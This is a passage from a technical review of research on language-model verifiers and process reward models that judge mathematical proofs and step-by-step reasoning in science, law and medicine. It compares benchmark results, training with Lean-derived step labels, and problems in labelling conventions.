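Counting recoverable errors as failures makes the judges look more lenient than they might be in practice. For example, a wrong reference to an earlier step can leave the mathematics intact, and for some purposes a judge would be right to accept the proof. Accepting a proof with a small error is also much less harmful in training than accepting a proof of something false, but both count equally in the verdict score.

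The expert annotators' labels may not be fully independent of the models either, because the annotators saw assessments and error predictions by models alongside each proof. They were instructed not to trust these, but a suggested error is hard to ignore, and they could also have missed errors that the models missed.

*QEDBENCH* provides a check with a different design, as it doesn't select proofs by how uncertain a judge is about them. Its 48 experts graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs on 272 problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate courses. The judges also had a marking rubric that the experts had refined. A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass, so it could pass with small faults of presentation.

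The closed GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and the older open-weight DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6%. This suggests that frequent false acceptance at this level is not just due to VerifierBench's selection of proofs or its rule on small slips. Open models varied widely, with Llama 4 Maverick accepting 74.8%. The judges rejected valid proofs much less often than on VerifierBench. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rejection rate of the seven, at 12.3%, whereas GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of the correct proofs on VerifierBench. GPT-5.5's over-strictness may therefore be due more to the choice of proofs and the instructions than its high rate suggests.

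### New proofs of familiar problems

Kong and colleagues describe the 94 test proofs as unseen, but they don't claim that the problems were unseen too. The training set contained other labelled proofs from VerifierBench and new proofs of every ProverBench problem. It could therefore have included an expert's explanation of the usual mistake in a problem, and a test proof could contain the same mistake. This matters little for grading ProverBench, because its problems are fixed and were already in the training set. For a developer who wants to train on new problems, the score of 82.1 may be too high. Testing the verifier on problems whose proofs were all kept out of training would show whether it is.

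The trained verifier may also have had more help, because its prompt in the pipeline includes a reference solution, which the judges on VerifierBench don't get. The comparison with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is fair only if they had the reference too. The two tests did differ in some way, since untrained Intern-S2 accepted 95.2% of the correct proofs on the full benchmark but only 76.1% on the 94, a drop too large to be chance.

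A reference solution can greatly improve a cheap judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave one to gpt-oss-120b and two closed models on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.5% of the proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Averaged over four runs, gpt-oss-120b's agreement was 85.1%, still level with the closed models at about a hundredth of Claude's cost. Naik and colleagues had found that when judges had no reference, open ones trailed closed ones by about ten points on similar proofs. gpt-oss-120b's published rates on all 1,000 proofs imply that it rejected about 82% of those that failed, more than twice its rate on VerifierBench. The problems differ, so the reference solution can't explain the whole difference. Developers often have a reference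 for textbook and exam problems, but not for open research questions.

Finally, the test is small, with only 94 proofs. The final verifier's rates are consistent with accepting 27 of 34 correct proofs and rejecting 51 of 60 flawed ones. If so, it accepted five or six more correct proofs than GPT-5.5 and rejected three more flawed ones. If the two models' verdicts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in balanced accuracy runs from about −2 to 23 points, although a proof-by-proof comparison would probably narrow it. The improvement over untrained Intern-S2 is better supported, with an interval of about 6 to 31 points by the same method.

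Grayzel found that a small sample can easily mislead: gpt-oss-120b led another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 1.5 points on the 200 proofs but trailed it by 3.1 points on the full 1,000. The 200 proofs also came from only 30 problems, so Grayzel repeated the comparison with the closed models by resampling whole problems instead of single proofs, and reached the same conclusion.

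## Training small open verifiers on labels from the Lean proof checker

Expert labels improved Kong and colleagues' verifier, but every label required someone with doctoral-level training to read a proof. Lean checks formal proofs mechanically, so it can be used to label steps without an expert. In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues used Lean to label proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, then trained small open-weight verifiers that read only the prose.

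Several prominent AI proofs of autumn 2026 had Lean versions that a computer checked directly. But most proofs still exist only as prose, and translating them into Lean is hard. Barkallah and colleagues noted in May 2026 that Lean's libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that formalising a piece of research can take experts months or years even with AI assistance.

### From a failed Lean step to a label

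The process starts from about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof of each in numbered steps, pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out in every step. The model gets one attempt and no feedback from Lean, because it would otherwise repair its mistakes, and the verifier needs real mistakes to learn from.

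Lean then checks the formal steps in order. If they all pass, every prose step gets the label "correct". If one fails, the steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

Lean can also reject a step whose mathematics is sound. One proof showed that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. It used $n = dk$ and the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$. Lean rejected the step only because the code used a library theorem in a form that the installed version didn't accept.

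A second model call filters out such cases using the proof and Lean's error message. The model can repair the syntax once without changing the mathematics, and the team keeps the proof if the repaired version passes. Otherwise, the model assigns the failure to one of ten classes, six mathematical and four formal, and the team discards proofs with a formal failure. When a proof passes Lean, the model checks that the prose matches the code.

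The corpus keeps proofs with mathematical errors, except those whose failing step contained phrases such as "invalid" or "does not follow", which the team removed. Other hints got through. In one problem, the model had to show that for every bound $N$, some $n > N$ divides the sum of the $k$-th powers of its divisors. It tried $n = 1$, which isn't larger than every $N$, and Lean stopped at the step that needed $1 > N$. That step is described in the prose as "the weak point of this attempted construction". A verifier trained on such proofs could learn to detect the writer's doubts instead of the error.

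The corpus contains 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 flawed) with 152,005 labelled steps. The proofs come mainly from NuminaMath, where three quarters are flawed, and Lean-Workbook, where 6% are. To stop the verifier from judging a proof by its source, the team repeated whichever kind of proof, correct or flawed, was rarer in each source until both were equally common in training. The few flawed Lean-Workbook proofs therefore appear many times.

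The team set aside 200 of the proofs, half of them flawed, as a test called LeanPRM-Bench.

### A reward for every step

Despite the name LeanPRM, the trained verifier is a generative critic that labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using the reward

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}[\hat v = v],$$

where $\hat v$ is the verifier's verdict and $v$ is the true one. For a correct proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, it is $R_c R_i$, where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. If a proof has no correct steps, $R_c$ is 1.

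In the paper's example, steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong. A verifier that flags only step 6 accepts all four correct steps, so $R_c = 1$, but catches only one of the two wrong ones, so $R_i = 1/2$. Its verdict on the whole proof is right, and the reward is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$.

Multiplying the two shares discourages a verifier from giving every step the same label. In the example, accepting every step gets a reward of 0, and rejecting every step gets only the 0.3 for the verdict. When an error comes late in a proof, flagging one step too early reduces the reward less than flagging one step too late. A verifier that flags steps 4, 5 and 6, for instance, has $R_c = 3/4$ and $R_i = 1$, for a reward of 0.825.

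### Lean labels compared with human labels

For the main comparison, the team trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for 500 updates each. They trained one on LeanPRM and one on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They trained the third to solve NuminaMath problems, rewarding correct final answers, to test whether mathematical training alone would produce a verifier.

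The LeanPRM-Bench column gives the share of proofs in which the verifier labelled every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns give balanced accuracy on whole solutions, the ProcessBench column gives balanced F1, and the PRMBench column shows how often the verifier found the first error.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
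|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Longer LeanPRM run | 78.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
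| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

With equal training, Lean labels gave better results than human labels on every benchmark except ProcessBench, with a 9.7-point lead on Hard2Verify. Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't make it a better verifier.

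The PRM800K verifier did about as well as the closed models on ProcessBench but trailed them by at least 17 points on Hard2Verify and 23 on IMO-GradingBench.

The comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones in general, because the training texts also differ. PRM800K has short solutions to problems with a final answer, and LeanPRM has proofs. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the text, the team would have to train on the same proofs with labels from another source, such as a language-model judge. They acknowledge this limitation.

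### Answers that do not parse

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 37.1 on Hard2Verify, below the 50 that a judge would score by accepting everything, because an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong regardless of the verdict on the proof. Qwen3-0.6B, also before training, gave well-formed labels for fewer than one in five solutions and scored 3.6.

The rule also makes a big difference for larger models. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 52.4 in this experiment but 77.6 when Pandit and colleagues tested it on the same solutions with a different prompt and a limit of 32,000 output tokens. The training configuration for LeanPRM allows 6,656, so a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it gives its labels.

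After LeanPRM training, the 8B model scored 66.7, below the untrained model's score under the more generous conditions. Much of the improvement over the untrained models on Hard2Verify may therefore come from learning to finish the answer in the right format. The lead over the PRM800K verifier is more informative because that verifier was trained on the same format, although its training on short solutions may have prepared it less well for long proofs.

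Formatting also explains why the 8B verifier did worse than the 4B one on Hard2Verify. The 8B model gave an unparsable answer for 9% of the solutions, compared with 2% for the 4B model. On the answers that did parse, the 8B model scored 74.7 and the 4B model 75.1. The two were also level on LeanPRM-Bench and nearly level on IMO-GradingBench, so doubling the model's size added little.

### Open and closed models on Hard2Verify in 2026

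The longer LeanPRM run came within two points of Claude Opus 5 on Hard2Verify and within seven of the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.1. Only 42 solutions are labelled correct, so each one changes balanced accuracy by 1.2 points, which makes the gap to Opus 5 very small. The run lasted 1,582 updates and used two earlier versions of the data before the final corpus, so it doesn't show how much the extra training alone helped.

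The closed models' scores may also be too low. By the same measure, the older GPT-5 scored 89.7 in tests by Pandit and colleagues, higher than any of the four newer models here. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B scored 83.9 in those tests, higher than the longer LeanPRM run. A developer who can run a 20-billion-parameter model may gain nothing from the trained 4B verifier on these proofs.

*Reasoning Jury* (August 2026) tested other recent models on Hard2Verify's step task. Its scores are balanced F1 on individual steps, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

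| Judge | Weights | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 83.9 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | open | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 69.4 |
| Best single copy of gpt-oss-120b | open | 69.3 |

Among single judges, GPT-5.4 was far ahead, and the best open model was level with Gemini. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b came close to GPT-5.4 by discussing the proof. Each copy first listed the errors it saw. A moderator, another copy of the model, then chose which one spoke next and asked it to defend its view or concede. The moderator saw only the discussion, not the proof, which was meant to stop it from acting as another judge.

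The method took about eleven model calls per solution, but gpt-oss-120b is so cheap that judging all 200 solutions cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one reading by Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement came from pooling the errors found in different readings. Taking every error that any juror reported did nearly as well as discussion on most panels, and better on two of six. A majority vote did much worse, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step.

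### Errors in the Lean labels

Lean's verdict on a formal step is exact, but the label it gives a prose step is reliable only if the formal step matches the prose. To test label accuracy, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the proofs without showing it the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

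In a second check, it judged 30 flagged steps from each of several error classes. It considered 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound in each of the four formal classes, so the team removed those classes. It also considered 13 of the 30 sound in each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities. These two classes account for roughly half of the remaining flawed proofs.

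The team believes that most of these steps were correct, but that their Lean code failed for a formal reason that the second model mistook for a mathematical one. Some may be real errors that the judge missed, especially since a Claude model also wrote the proofs. Even if the judge was always right, finding 26 sound steps out of 60 gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 56% for the share of bad labels in these classes.

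One of the paper's examples looks mislabelled. The problem is to prove that, among 1,985 distinct whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a fourth power. Nine primes are below 26, so each number has one of $2^9 = 512$ patterns of odd and even exponents. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square.

Step 5 correctly uses induction to show that $n$ of these numbers contain at least $(n - 512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. If there are more than 512 numbers, two must share a pattern. Removing that pair leaves $n - 2$ numbers, which by induction contain at least $(n - 514)/2$ pairs, and adding the pair back gives $(n - 512)/2$. However, Lean rejected the paired code, and the paper says the prose doesn't justify the count.

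The first error in the prose is at step 6, which counts the square roots of the products as if no two pairs shared a root. But $1 \times 36$ and $4 \times 9$ both equal $6^2$. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both flagged step 6 as the first error, and LeanPRM-Bench marked them wrong. The verifier from the longer run flagged step 5 and got full credit.

Such labels lower the score that a perfect judge would get on LeanPRM-Bench. If 40 of the 100 flawed proofs had a sound step marked as the first error, a perfect judge would score 60% on that half of the benchmark and 80% overall. The best closed model scored 80.3, and all four closed models were marked wrong on the same 26 proofs in their first runs. For some of these proofs, the benchmark's label may be wrong rather than the models' answers.

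Labels of "correct" are nearly always right, but many labels of "incorrect" are wrong, so training pushes the verifier to reject sound steps. This could help on Hard2Verify, because small verifiers tend to be too lenient. But Zhou and colleagues found that a stricter verifier also rejects more correct work. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the LeanPRM verifier's improvement comes from greater strictness and how much from better judgement.

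### When a missing justification counts as an error

ProcessBench and LeanPRM use different rules for steps that are true but not properly justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas LeanPRM treats the first unjustified step as the first error. A verifier that follows LeanPRM's rule will therefore lose points on ProcessBench by rejecting some solutions labeled correct, or by flagging a step before the labeled error.

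Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this conflict explains most of the PRM800K verifier's 8.1-point lead on ProcessBench. During the longer run, the number of flags placed before the first error marked in the benchmark rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data changed during the run, and nobody has checked whether the early flags mark real gaps. The PRM800K verifier also trained on short solutions similar to those in ProcessBench, which could account for some of its lead.

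Hard2Verify's rules are closer to LeanPRM's. Its annotators fail a step for an "unfounded logical leap" and fail every later step that depends on an error. Some of the LeanPRM verifier's advantage on Hard2Verify may come from learning a similar standard. The LeanPRM team did not use PRMBench's usual score because that benchmark labels only the faulty steps themselves as wrong, so the score would have penalised a verifier for rejecting every later step.

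Three of the four closed models scored above 84 on ProcessBench and above 80 on Hard2Verify with the same prompt. A capable judge can therefore do well under either convention, so conventions can't explain everything.

Some labeling conventions are hard to guess, however. The goal of one LeanPRM-Bench proof is to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratic functions is zero. The proof stops at step 19, which only introduces the letter $S$ for a sum. This definition is harmless, but the benchmark labels it incorrect because the proof ends there without reaching its conclusion. All four closed models accepted the step, and the verifier from the longer run rejected it. A judge should notice that the proof is unfinished, but the prompt didn't explain that the last step of an unfinished proof counts as incorrect.

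### Choosing among sixteen proofs

A verifier can also help pick a good proof from several attempts. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of its 30 problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues drew 16 proofs of a problem at a time and chose one at random from those the verifier accepted. With the LeanPRM verifier, the chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random selection from all 16.

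The gain of 3.5 points is about one more problem in 30, which is smaller than one would expect from the verifier's balanced accuracy of 66.4%. If the verifier accepted 66.4% of correct proofs and rejected 66.4% of flawed ones on every problem, and a third of each problem's proofs were correct, the chosen proof would be correct about half the time.

One likely reason is that the problems differ in difficulty. If nearly all proofs of a problem are wrong, a verifier gets credit for rejecting them but has few good proofs to pick. It may thus be better at recognising problems that models usually get wrong than at telling good proofs from bad ones for the same problem. GRPO depends on telling them apart, because it compares proofs of the same problem with each other. The LeanPRM verifier's benchmark scores may therefore overstate how useful it would be as a reward.

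### Step labels from formal logic

Labelling steps with a proof checker predates LeanPRM. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) used the location of Lean's first error to label steps for a verifier that judged formal output. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a verifier trained on formal steps would also work on prose.

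The FoVer method produced 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions. The automatic solver Z3 checked the steps from logic puzzles, which make up half of the total. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the rest, which come from formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

FoVer judges each step separately. Suppose the premises are that $A$ implies $B$, that $B$ implies $C$, and that $A$ is true. Deriving $B$ from $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" is a valid first step. If the second step then derives $C$ from $B$ and "$A$ implies $B$", it is invalid because it cites the wrong premise. Z3 tests a step by looking for a case in which the facts the step uses are true and its conclusion is false. LeanPRM would also count every step after the second as wrong, whereas FoVer assumes that earlier steps hold and can still mark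 later ones correct.

Training on these labels made both models better at judging prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step scored higher than a wrong one (AUROC) rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. AUROC needs no threshold, so it doesn't penalise a verifier that gives every step a lower score. ProcessBench's usual score does penalise such strictness, so FoVer's improvement doesn't contradict LeanPRM's lack of one.

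The improvement was smaller when the PRMs were used to choose the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four sets of math problems rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM.

FoVer can also make a verifier too strict. In one example, the task was to find a whole number $x$ with $3/5 < x/7 < 7/9$, and the solution rounded the upper limit for $x$ from 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding doesn't change the answer, which is 5, but FoVer training lowered the Llama PRM's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that training on formal labels may make a verifier reject steps that are acceptable but not strictly precise.

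## Step-level verifiers in science, law and medicine

Moving a verifier from competition mathematics to legal essays changes both the subject and the form of the problem. Checking a step may require knowing a statute or a precedent, and an essay has no final answer to compare with a key. Tests on proofs changed only the form. Most experiments in science, law and medicine have changed only the subject, because their questions still have known answers, as did the science questions on which Gupta and colleagues certified answers. Records of AI agents at work come closer to changing both, although a program can usually check whether the agent completed its task. None of these experiments tests a verifier on the individual steps of a free-form legal opinion or treatment plan, so there is almost no evidence on how verifiers perform when both the subject and the form change.

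### Mathematics PRMs on multiple-choice questions

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs trained on mathematics on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote several solutions to each question, and each PRM scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Weighted majority voting then added up the scores of the solutions that gave each answer and chose the answer with the highest total. For example, if three solutions answer B with scores of 0.3 each and two answer C with scores of 0.8 each, C wins by 1.6 to 0.9.

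The table shows the gain in percentage points over an unweighted vote among 16 solutions. One PRM comes from the Math-Shepherd project, and the other is a Qwen model trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

| Subject | Unweighted vote (%) | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with the Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
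| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.40 | +0.71 |

The PRMs helped in subjects that involve calculation and did very little elsewhere. The law set has 145 questions, so the Qwen PRM's gain there is about half a question. A PRM that gives every solution the same score, high or low, leaves the vote unchanged, so a gain near zero doesn't show that a PRM is too lenient with legal reasoning.

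Zeng and colleagues then made training data in all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which was given the correct answers, checked each solution for its first bad step. VersaPRM, the PRM trained on this data, beat the mathematics PRMs in every subject. In law, it beat the unweighted vote by 7.9%, or about eleven questions if the figure is in percentage points.

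Training on a variety of subjects helped. Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second PRM did better, even on mathematics, so VersaPRM hadn't simply learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions. A version built on a Qwen mathematics model did worse than the Llama version, which the team attributed to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

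This labelling method depends on an answer key. When Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones. They then repeated the labelling without the key or the definitions of good and bad steps, and agreement on the solutions first labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%. The test doesn't show which omission did more harm, because they removed both at once. But an essay has no answer key to give the labelling model, and they left open-ended problems to future work.

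### Judging steps or whole answers

VersaPRM showed that training in many subjects helps a PRM, but not that scoring each step is the best use of that training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four kinds of verifier built from the same open-weight models:

- A PRM's lowest step score becomes the solution's score.
- A whole-answer scorer reads the full solution and gives it one number.
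- A step critic writes a critique with a verdict on each step and stops at the first error.
- A whole-answer critic writes a critique and gives one verdict at the end.

The step-level verifiers were trained on step labels, including those made for VersaPRM, while the whole-answer verifiers were trained only on whether each solution's final answer matched the answer key.

On mathematics, the PRM beat the whole-answer scorer, and both critics did better than either at picking the best of several solutions. On MMLU-Pro, the whole-answer critic did best, the PRM and the whole-answer scorer performed about equally well, and the step critic did worst. The whole-answer critic also did best on GPQA. On medical and legal exam questions, both critics clearly beat both scorers.

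Lee and colleagues give several reasons why judging steps works less well on long reasoning. The simplest is that errors accumulate. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the logarithm of the score is a sum, and so is its error:

$$\log \hat f - \log f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t,$$

where $\hat f$ is the verifier's score, $f$ is the true one, $T$ is the number of steps and $e_t$ is the error on step $t$. If the errors are independent, average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the sum is $T\sigma^2$, which grows in proportion to the length. Lee and colleagues prove that the error grows at least this fast even if nearby errors are somewhat correlated. For a whole-answer verifier, they prove a limit that doesn't depend on length, but this assumes that the variance of its error is itself limited. Their experiments agree with the theory, since the two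 verifiers that judged steps got much worse on longer solutions than the two that judged whole answers.

Solutions that go wrong and then recover are a second difficulty. PRMs are usually trained on data that treats everything after the first error as wrong, and step critics stop at that error, so neither can give credit for a correction. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The verifiers that judged steps did especially badly on these solutions, and larger verifiers did worse than smaller ones.

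However, that result depends on what counts as a good verdict. Lee and colleagues marked a verifier right if it accepted a solution with a correct final answer. Some of the 15.3% correct their mistakes, but others reach the right answer by luck, and a developer who cares about sound reasoning would want the verifier to reject those. The whole-answer verifiers did use the reasoning. When the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, their scores dropped sharply.

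The PRM's accuracy also fell quickly when Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The step critic was less sensitive to wrong labels, but the way the team selected its training examples made it less effective. They kept a written critique only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. A long critique has more chances to disagree, so this rule removed many of the long examples. On MMLU-Pro it left 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the whole-answer critic, and the step critic then had to judge solutions longer than most of those it had trained on. The step critic helped least in the subjects where this length mismatch was largest (correlation −0.625). Relaxing the rule kept more of the long examples but did not do much to reduce the mismatch or improve the results, so the explanation remains unproven.

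The whole-answer critic is therefore a good choice for exam questions with a key, if the developer can accept its running time, which was over a hundred times the scorers' per solution. But its training depends on the key, both to label solutions and to discard critiques with the wrong verdict. On open-ended problems, experts would have to supply the correct verdicts, as they did for Kong and colleagues' proof verifier. Lee and colleagues trained their critics only by imitation, so the comparison doesn't cover step critics trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one trained on LeanPRM.

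### Natural errors in science and logic

Choosing among answers tests a step-level verifier only indirectly. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether verifiers can find the first wrong step outside mathematics. The benchmark has 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro, so they again differ from mathematics questions in subject but not in form.

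Fifteen open and closed models made the errors naturally while attempting the problems. Three people labelled each solution. Those who labelled the science solutions had a bachelor's degree in the subject, and a professional annotation company supplied the others. If the three disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their labels over two rounds. The team dropped about 15% of the solutions, mostly because no two annotators agreed or because the labels conflicted with the answer key.

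The scores below use ProcessBench's measure, averaged over the subjects in each group. The general models ran with their extended reasoning switched off.

| Verifier | Weights | ProcessBench | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 83.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 79.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 72.7 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | open | 75.2 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
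| Qwen3-32B | open | 65.9 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | open (PRM) | 78.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| VersaPRM | open (PRM) | 51.5 | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | open (PRM) | 73.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 52.6 | 23.9 | 21.0 |

Every verifier scored lower than on ProcessBench, partly because the solutions average 13.7 steps, about twice as many, which makes it harder to identify the exact step where an error occurs. Length can't explain the differences between verifiers, though. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost the same on ProcessBench, but over the nine subjects the PRM averaged 37.4 and DeepSeek 55.4. On problems that require inferring a cause from its effects, the PRM scored 8.5, about what blind guessing could achieve, while DeepSeek scored 71.4.

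Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average from 50.1 to 58.9, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 55.4 to 56.7, and Gemini's from 63.8 to 64.4. The best closed model led the best open one by about eight points. Sun and colleagues didn't test the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was level with GPT-5.5 on Kong and colleagues' graduate-level proofs, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The annotators also recorded the type of each error. When the first wrong step rested on a false piece of outside knowledge, the four best PRMs accepted that step and everything before it in 67.2% of solutions, compared with 28.9% for four of the best general models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had its lowest science score in biology, where such errors are the most common type. The general models flagged a sound step before the real error slightly more often than the PRMs did. GPT-5.5 did this unusually often, in 41.7% of the flawed solutions.

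VersaPRM had the best average of the small PRMs, at 34.1, and was the best PRM of any size in biology. But its training questions also came from MMLU-Pro, so they may include some of the science questions it was tested on.

### Training on planning problems

VersaPRM was trained on examples from many subjects, whereas *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* tried data with no subject knowledge. A planning problem gives a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions, such as rearranging a stack of blocks. A program can work out the best plan, so it can score any action exactly. An impossible action, such as lifting a block with another on top, scores 0. An action that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, one that the agent must later undo scores 0.5, a valid but inefficient one scores 0.75, and a best possible one scores 1. The researchers turned almost a million such actions into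 English sentences and added them to existing mathematics data.

The PRMs had to identify the first wrong step in solutions from MR-Ben, a collection that covers several subjects. The table shows their scores on ProcessBench's measure without and with the planning data.

| Model and its mathematics labels | Medicine | All subjects except mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 24.0 → 35.5 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
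| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 23.9 → 30.0 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 2.1 → 9.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained further | 23.5 → 26.7 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The planning data contains no medical facts, so something else must have improved the medical scores. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* suggests that the PRMs learned to check whether a step's preconditions hold. They may also have become stricter, which raises the score of a PRM that accepts too many steps. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, the Math-Shepherd version located 13.6% of errors with the planning data, up from 4.0% without it, but accepted 79.7% of correct solutions, down from 96.7%.

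All of these PRMs are still weak in absolute terms, even after the gains. Sun and colleagues tested the further-trained Qwen model on LSR-Ben and found a smaller improvement, from 26.5 to 28.8.

### Inserted errors in medical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test for medicine. It has 6,500 questions from seven medical collections, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one that language models altered to include errors. The errors fall into 14 types, such as skipping a safety check, recommending a treatment that ignores the patient's circumstances, or making a diagnosis without considering alternatives. Although the subject is different, the questions take the same form, since each has a known answer.

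In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, and relies on it in two later steps. The reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. The invented result is wrong even if it is medically plausible, because nothing in the patient's record supports it.

Eighty-six physicians at leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the altered reasoning, and a second physician usually checked the first one's work. On a sample that two physicians labelled independently, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps (kappa 0.69). But the team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the 1,600 questions that lacked this support, more than a tenth of the candidates. The dropped questions probably include many where medical judgement differs from the models' judgement.

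The table's overall score is the one used by PRMBench, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. A verifier that accepts every step gets 38.5.

| Verifier | Weights | Overall score | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 63.6 | 41.5 |
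| Best mathematics PRM | open (PRM) | 62.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | open | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| Med-PRM-Reward | open (medical PRM) | 56.1 | 83.8 |
| QwQ-32B | open | 39.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the benchmark's data | open (PRM) | 86.6 | 75.7 |

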